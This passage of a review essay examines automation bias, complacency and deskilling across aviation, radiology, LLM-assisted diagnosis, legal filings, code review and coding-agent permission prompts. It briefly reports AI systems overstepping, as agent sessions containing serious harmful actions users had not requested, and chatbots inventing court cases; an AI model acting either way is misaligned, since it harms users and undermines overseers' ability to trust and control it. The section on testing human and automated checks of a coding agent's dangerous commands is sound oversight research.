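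The meta-analysis supports Parasuraman and Manzey's model only indirectly. It assessed performance after a breakdown by how well people did the task by hand once the automation had stopped completely. Someone who knew immediately that it had stopped could still do badly through lack of practice. The researchers also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, so the results cannot show that lost awareness caused those errors.

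Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, acknowledged that the effect on situation awareness was weak and that a correlation did not establish a cause. He also described an experiment closer to the 2010 model. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials in which the automation worked perfectly, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The warning that the arm was near a hazard also failed.

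The autopilot helped people most when the coordinates were right and led to the worst performance when they were wrong. The guidance line alone gave some of the benefit and did little harm when the coordinates were wrong. This test did depend on people's attention, because they had to notice that the arm was going the wrong way. Wickens reported that a simulation of where people look, based on the SEEV model, accurately predicted how much worse they did.

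An experiment that changed people's awareness directly would give better evidence that awareness matters. In another experiment that Wickens described, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would create a new conflict. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes in profile. This group answered more questions about the traffic correctly and coped much better with the bad advice. But the display also made a vertical conflict easier to see, so it might have helped even a controller whose attention had never slipped.

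### The dispute over realistic work

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such results could guide the design of complex workplaces. They argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They preferred to build design principles from observations of the complex systems themselves.

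Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own test, which used expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three degrees of automation provided by a computerised system. When a valve failed to close, they handled the problem no worse with more automation, and their measured situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

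Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The broken valve was part of the plant, and the system that guided the crews kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. A test of the 2010 model would need the aid to recommend a wrong step or fail to detect the broken valve.

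The measure of awareness is also open to doubt. Operators were asked how important various plant readings were, not what the readings were at the time. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so the benefit of automation could not be compared with its drawbacks.

The remaining objections are weaker. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the process, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. But pilots often repeat their profession's beliefs about automation, and operators may do the same. Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few. If each crew worked in every condition, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, with an average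 change about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the changes.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the first objection, arguing that researchers had said too little about what counts as an automation failure. They used three aviation safety events to challenge a definition they considered too narrow. Eastern 401 raises the same difficulty. Its autopilot was working as designed, so if only malfunctions count, the best-known case of poor monitoring in aviation did not involve an automation failure.

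A wider definition would include Eastern 401, because the autopilot was not doing what the crew believed it was doing. It would still exclude the nuclear study, because the broken valve gave the crews no reason to think the computerised procedures were wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are therefore good evidence that more automation need not make experts worse at handling a fault in the plant, but they provide little evidence about how experts would handle a fault in the automation. The 18 experiments cover failures of the automation itself, but provide little evidence about experts. The research still lacks an experiment in which professional crews, on a realistic simulator, use an aid that has worked for a long time and then gives wrong advice, while researchers record what the crews check before they accept it.

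## Experiments with AI advice

Studies of doctors cover parts of that missing experiment. In some, a camera tracked radiologists' eyes as they read breast X-rays with an aid that was sometimes wrong. In others, physicians diagnosed written cases with help from a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. But an AI aid differs from an autopilot in several ways, so the earlier findings probably don't all apply equally well to these doctors.

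### How an AI aid differs from cockpit automation

| Feature | Typical cockpit automation | Typical AI decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures are very rare | Errors are fairly common, and more so for some kinds of case |
| Competing tasks | Flying, radio calls, checklists | Anything from none to a busy clinic |
| Cost of checking | A glance at an instrument | From a second look at an image to an hour of reading |
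| Independent evidence | Separate instruments | An image or a patient, but for written answers often only sources the system chose |
| Where errors fall | Seldom where the instruments are hard to read | Often in cases that people also find hard |
| Could the user do the task alone? | Yes, pilots train for it | Sometimes, though the aid may do it better |
| Feedback | Usually within seconds or minutes | Often after months, or never |

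An aid that is wrong one time in ten gives its users far more failures to learn from than an autopilot does. Experiments with a single surprising failure are therefore less relevant to such an aid than those with frequent wrong advice, such as the one by Rovira and colleagues. But people learn only from failures they recognise. A pilot soon sees that the aircraft has flown through its assigned altitude, while a radiologist who clears a woman with cancer may learn of the mistake a year or two later, if at all. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to worry more about learned carelessness, even though the Berlin experiments found no sign of it within two hours.

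The findings on competing tasks, however, suggest that complacency may be less of a problem in some uses of AI. In the 1993 experiment, people with only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, and a physician with one written case on a screen is in a similar position. A physician in a consultation, like a pilot, has several tasks to handle at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and it reported a sign of overreliance.

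Checking a chatbot's answer can mean finding and reading a paper. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of statements in such conversations contain a claim worth checking, more than anyone can realistically check. This strengthens Moray's objection that missed errors do not prove complacency. Under the formula for the best interval between checks, a check that takes 100 times as much effort should happen a tenth as often.

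The most important difference between aviation automation and AI advice may be that AI errors are more likely to fall on cases that people also find hard. A broken autothrottle does not make the airspeed indicator harder to read, but a faint tumour is hard for both a computer and a radiologist to see. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reported signs that a mammography aid tended to miss the same cancers as its users.

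The same pattern appears with a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. Their figures imply that CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions the physicians had first answered wrongly and 9% of those they had first answered correctly.

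In Skitka's aviation study with gauges and a map, people without the aid responded correctly to nearly all the events that the aid got wrong, so a person who paid attention was an excellent backup. With AI advice, however, the person may be weakest on the same cases where the AI fails. Some people who give a wrong answer after wrong advice would have given the same answer without it.

### Marks on a mammogram

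Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might show cancer. A specialist reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the British trial that began this line of research, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without CAD, and on average it made no significant difference. The trial included too few cancers that CAD missed to show what happens when it fails.

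In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the computer aid had missed. Twenty readers examined the cases with the aid. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without it.

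| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the aid and 54% when they did not, so the difference remained.

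The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the aid also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the aid should have helped. That difference may be due to chance, or the group may have been less inclined to recall anyone. But the gap was nine percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so a general difference between the groups probably does not explain all of the larger gap.

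Alberdi and colleagues also thought that the readers might have been acting sensibly. The aid placed about two marks on an average case, most of them on harmless features, so the absence of marks was more informative than their presence. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the aid leaves no marks on the films of 5% of the women with cancer and 30% of those without it. Of the 2,980 women with unmarked films, four have cancer. For a woman with an unmarked film, the risk is therefore one in 745 rather than one in 125, which is a good reason to clear her if the film shows only a doubtful shadow.

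The readers were not told that the experiment had changed those odds. Each set of 60 films in the earlier trial had one or two unmarked cancers, whereas this set had nine. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Readers could therefore appear biased because they kept a habit that had suited the earlier films.

The readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have found an abnormality and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. Their decisions alone don't show which happened. Stopping early is closer to complacency, while dismissing an unmarked abnormality means using the aid for diagnosis, which its makers did not intend.

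### Does expertise protect people?

The aid's effect in the British trial varied between readers, which the average result did not show. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial, measuring each reader's skill as the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled. For the 44 less skilled readers, the aid raised the recall of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered the recall of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points.

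The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 3 to 26 points), and the researchers chose the dividing lines after examining the data. The best performers in one session also tend to do worse in another, with or without an aid. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this explained the result, because the readers' skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers they recalled without the aid.

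Two later experiments suggest instead that experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

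According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists were affected nearly as much as the inexperienced ones. These drops overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because they also include the loss of help from correct suggestions.

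*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 scans, with and without an AI aid. When the aid wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers is weak evidence that the AI's errors didn't affect them.

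The type of error may explain why the best readers were hurt in one study and protected in the other. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it. When an aid fails to mark a difficult cancer, nothing directs the expert's attention to it, so expertise helps only if the expert keeps searching.

### Deliberately wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to judge AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were all sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM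 Clinician.

Other physicians, who didn't know which participants had received the errors, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

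The harm in the flawed cases was presumably about twice these averages, because the other three cases contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. So wrong advice often misled them, but they still usually reached the right diagnosis, partly because some never consulted the advice.

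The trial had no group that worked unaided, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Such tests are still needed with newer models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in half the cases. Its 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw warning cues.

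*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* compares people with and without AI, although on logic puzzles rather than professional work. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, the researchers randomly varied whether an AI assistant gave correct or incorrect answers to puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. Participants decided when to consult it. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, the assistant would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

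In one of the experiments, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned how they had done on each puzzle rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% without the money and feedback, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still accepted more than half of it. The improvement fits the idea that fast feedback restores checking, but the money may have helped as much as the feedback.

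### Two kinds of reliance in the same physicians

Chanda and colleagues measured separately how physicians responded to good and bad advice. The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight did not change and one got worse.

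When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Anyone who always deferred to CORA would have scored near 100% on the first measure and near zero on the second, so these physicians used at least some judgement.

Their view of the citations made a large difference:

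| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seems to support a wrong answer may therefore persuade a physician to abandon a right one. But the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to think the sources supported it, in which case the rating was as much a result of the decision as a cause of it. A trial could settle this by showing different physicians the same wrong answer with different citations.

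Recording an answer before showing the advice also shows which errors people made without the AI. In 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician had already been wrong alone. A study that measures only agreement could count many of these as harm from the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counted automation bias whenever a radiology resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, although the resident might have given the same answer without it.

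The drawback is that people who have written down an answer may defend it. A doctor in a clinic might read the AI's answer before forming a view, and so could be less resistant to bad advice than the participants in this experiment were.

### Studies that recorded checking

The Berlin researchers distinguished between different routes to a commission error, but trials that record only final answers cannot show which one a participant took. Eye tracking can at least show whether a radiologist looked at the part of the image that contradicted the aid.

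The strongest evidence that readers look less when given AI advice comes from a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader found 71% of cancers normally, but only 39% when the AI had failed to flag them. In those cases, readers also looked at fewer places and for less time. A meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, apparently about the same study, describes ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers served as their own comparison group, which avoids the main weakness of Alberdi and colleagues' study.

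The eye movements favour the explanation that readers stopped searching early, but do not quite establish it. People look longer at something once they recognise it as suspicious, so a reader who glanced at a tumour and failed to recognise it would also have a short gaze record, whether or not the AI had discouraged further searching.

Advice does not always make people examine an image less. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around possible tumours, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. When the box was correct, the radiologists found the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner with it, but spent about five seconds longer on the image and looked over more of the lungs. They seemed to locate the tumour quickly and then check the rest.

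Because every radiologist read the images with boxes first, some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity with the images or the task. One of the three radiologists also worked much faster than the others with boxes, spending about five seconds on each image while they spent 13 to 15. Among 12 X-rays with a tumour but no box, the fast reader was right about only two, compared with eight when reading without the aid. The other two did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. Three people are too few to establish that fast readers rely more on AI, but the results show that an average can hide one person's serious problem.

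In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. According to Matsumoto and colleagues' summary, radiologists were more accurate with AI support, looked longer at suspicious areas and covered less of the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

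Researchers can record whether chatbot users open the cited sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several systems and found that ChatGPT users checked references most, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12%. User satisfaction was still high. Checking at these rates would miss most false citations, but the rates don't directly measure complacency. Someone who knows the subject may recognise a sound answer without opening a source, and a wrong answer in a user study has few consequences. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking more completely by logging independent internet searches as well as clicks on the chatbot's links.

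Making answers easier to check helps only if the evidence remains independent. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged the accuracy of AI-generated answers using either the full source document, relevant passages picked out by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People given the passages worked faster than those given the full document and were about as accurate. People given the explanation also worked faster, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, they were checking one automated output against another.

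In an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations also failed to help clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% accurate when explanations were added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Good advice that people reject

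A person can also lose accuracy by using AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, and that the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

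The physicians with GPT-4 therefore gained little from a system that far outperformed them. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked poor questions and never received good advice. The trial is evidence that access to a good model does not guarantee better decisions, but it does not separate the effect of rejecting correct advice from the effect of asking poor questions.

Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In one, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but slowed them down. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician did. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

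*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found the same gap when an AI filled in chest X-ray reports for radiologists to correct. The study measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, in which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Radiologists scored 0.58 when they wrote reports freely and 0.71 when they corrected the AI's drafts, but the AI alone scored 0.81. Their changes must therefore, on balance, have made the drafts less accurate. The radiologists rated the AI as useful but had limited trust in it.

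Physicians using CORA lost accuracy in this way too. In 61 of 171 decisions where CORA had offered the right answer, they kept their own wrong one. Doubting CORA lowered their accuracy even when no citation seemed to support its answer. When the two disagreed in these cases and one was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times, but the physicians adopted CORA's right answer only 17 times.

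A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors simply copied an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, using a classifier that could barely tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out occasional overreliance, which would hardly change the notes overall. Copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot's advice resembled what doctors would have written anyway.

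### When a person improves on the AI

Whether human review makes decisions more accurate depends on both kinds of mistake. Suppose that an aid is right 95% of the time. Let k be the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then:

team accuracy = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.05k

In 2,000 decisions, the aid gives 1,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If w is 1%, the person wrongly changes 19 of the right answers. Someone who corrects half of the aid's errors adds 50 right answers, a net gain of 31, which raises accuracy from 95% to 96.6%. Someone who corrects only a fifth of them adds 20, a net gain of one, and accuracy barely rises, to 95.1%.

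If an AI aid is right 95% of the time, reviewing its answers is more accurate than accepting them all only if 0.05k > 0.95w, where k is the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and w is the probability that they override a right one. The reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. For an aid that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99. Better AI thus makes it harder for a reviewer to improve accuracy, even if the reviewer is no more complacent than before.

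CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so for their review to improve accuracy, physicians needed to be more than seven times as likely to correct its errors as to override its right answers. They were only about three times as likely. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (k = 34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (w = 10%). The team accuracy was therefore 82.6%, about five points lower than if physicians had accepted all of CORA's answers.

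Resisting bad advice more often would not have closed that gap. The physicians had been right on their own in only 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so keeping all of those answers would have raised k to 52%. To match CORA, they would still have had to reduce w from 10% to about 7%. Telling people to be more sceptical in general would probably raise both k and w, and it would help only if they became better at judging which answers to doubt.

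However, if correcting one of the aid's errors is worth as much as preserving ten of its right answers, the required ratio for a 95% reliable aid falls from 19 to 1.9. The value of k may also be higher in practice than in these experiments, because a written case gives the doctor and the AI almost the same information, while a doctor who has examined the patient may know something the AI does not.

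## Evidence from AI in everyday professional use

Records from law, programming and medicine cover work that other people depend on, whereas participants in an experiment know that no client or patient depends on their answer. But these records usually show what a person submitted or approved, and seldom what the person looked at first, so several explanations can fit the same record.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
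|---|---|---|
| Reduced checking | People check less as uneventful use builds up, even when they have time | Log what people open, and plant harmless errors |
| Lost skill | People do worse with the aid switched off, even when they have time | Test the same people without the aid, before and after they start using it |
| Time pressure | People check more when their workload falls | Compare the same person's busy and quiet weeks |
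| Justified reliance | More checking would cost more than the errors it caught | Measure the aid's errors and their cost, whatever users accepted |

### False citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and some lawyers have cited them. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) by Vaquill, a legal technology company. Vaquill counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October.

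These totals can't show whether lawyers are checking less, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The count rose about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025, but if AI-assisted filings rose 20-fold, lawyers became more careful. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for. Charlotin includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, account for most of the American cases.

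The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) also covers a separate claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant and his solicitor had put 45 citations before the court, and 18 of the cases did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and had complete confidence in it. His solicitor relied on it without looking up the cases, which the court called a "lamentable failure" to make a basic check.

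The court accepted that the solicitor did not know the cases were false. His own lawyer said a barrister had also seen the documents and had not pointed out the problem. Each of them could have assumed that someone else had checked, which fits Mosier and Skitka's idea that people feel less responsible for shared work. The solicitor was trusting his client, though, and only the client had trusted a machine.

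In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), a New York case, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases a lawyer had cited did not exist. The lawyer testified that he "didn't have the time" to visit a law library, where he could have used a commercial database. Instead he put his brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, which did little to help because he never checked the citations himself.

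After another defendant's lawyer exposed the false citations, the man who had filed them included a false quotation in his written explanation to the court and cited another nonexistent case in a brief the next month. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, people who had seen an aid fail kept checking it closely. But judges have most reason to write long opinions about people who repeat an error, so this case is weak evidence of how most lawyers react. Failla also found that he had acted in bad faith, which is worse than relying on an aid too much. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that he either knew that his cases were not valid law or consciously avoided finding out.

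Time pressure may explain some of these lapses. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge fined two attorneys over invented legal authorities but spared a local colleague who said he had received the brief at the last minute. However, lack of time is also an obvious excuse, and Failla disbelieved much of what the New York lawyer told her.

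Justified reliance is the least convincing explanation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research tools that retrieve real documents. At 17%, if errors were independent, ten unchecked answers would all be free of hallucinations only about 16% of the time. If checking that a case exists takes a minute, the New York lawyer could have checked all 60 in an hour. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it.

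Court staff could get better evidence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and asking the lawyers whether they had used AI. This would give separate error rates for filings prepared with and without AI. Comparing filings finished days early with those finished on the deadline would help show how much time pressure matters.

### Code review when the workload doubles

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it joins the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many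 as in early 2025. Review changed too:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

A heavier workload explains much of the fall in commented reviews, even though the fall looks like complacency. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from 39% to 21%, but the number with one still rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the same reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had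 a fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and to have handled the extra work by approving it quickly or leaving it to the AI.

After the goal was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. This counts against the idea that reviewers relaxed because they trusted code written by AI, since they would then have examined it less than other code. Late in the study, managers also chose to let some changes through on automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was company policy.

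The human reviewers could still have become complacent about the AI reviewer. Someone who sees that it found no problems may approve the change without reading it. An approval without comments doesn't show whether this happened, because someone who reads good code carefully may also leave no comments.

It is also hard to tell whether less human review did any harm. The share of submitted changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Programmers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

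Wider surveys of code review give conflicting results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time. It presents this as a possible sign of reduced attention. But the figure fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, and it would also fall if programmers submitted longer changes that needed no more discussion. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, in projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from people. In both studies, the additional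 comments might reflect closer attention or worse code.

A company could separate these explanations by planting harmless defects in a few changes and recording which ones reviewers catch. If reviewers catch more in quiet weeks, workload is the main problem. If they miss just as many in quiet weeks, but only in changes where the AI reviewer reported nothing, they are probably relying on it too much.

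### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate would also be high if nearly all the commands were fine.

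A user's approval rate reveals little about how well they catch dangerous requests. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, ten are dangerous. A careful user rejects nine of them, along with 291 harmless requests that would have wasted time. A careless user rejects one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless user approves nine dangerous ones and the careful user approves only one.

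The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything they see. Plans come up less often than permission requests and give users more to disagree with. A rejection may also just be a request for a different approach.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic wanted to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

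This is better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate, because the danger was visible in the request and reading it would have taken seconds. The decline also fits learned carelessness, which the Berlin experiments looked for but did not find. But fatigue could cause the same decline, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and other researchers would need to repeat it.

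Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved commands by hand contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. This comparison is closer to everyday work, but the two groups of users may have differed in skill or in the tasks they gave the agent.

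According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the increase in autonomy as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that some users may simply have switched off a default setting they disliked.

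The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had not stopped watching. They may have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. But if the agent does more in each turn when it doesn't need approval, interruptions per action could have fallen. To judge whether these users were checking enough, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions the users failed to interrupt.

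### Complacency and lost skill in colonoscopy

Wiener and Curry listed complacency and erosion of competence as separate hazards of automation. A complacent person misses a problem they could have found because they don't look closely enough, while someone who has lost skill may miss it even when looking closely. Switching the automation off helps to distinguish the two, because people then have no machine to rely on.

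In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used an AI that points out growths in the bowel performed without it. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

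Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network reports the 95% confidence interval for this fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Older patients and men have more adenomas, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

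A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The first officers who returned from the L-1011 to the Boeing 707 raised a similar concern in 1980. The evidence also has a similar weakness, because the study did not compare these centres with others that had not introduced AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or if the doctors had become busier, detection would have fallen even without AI.

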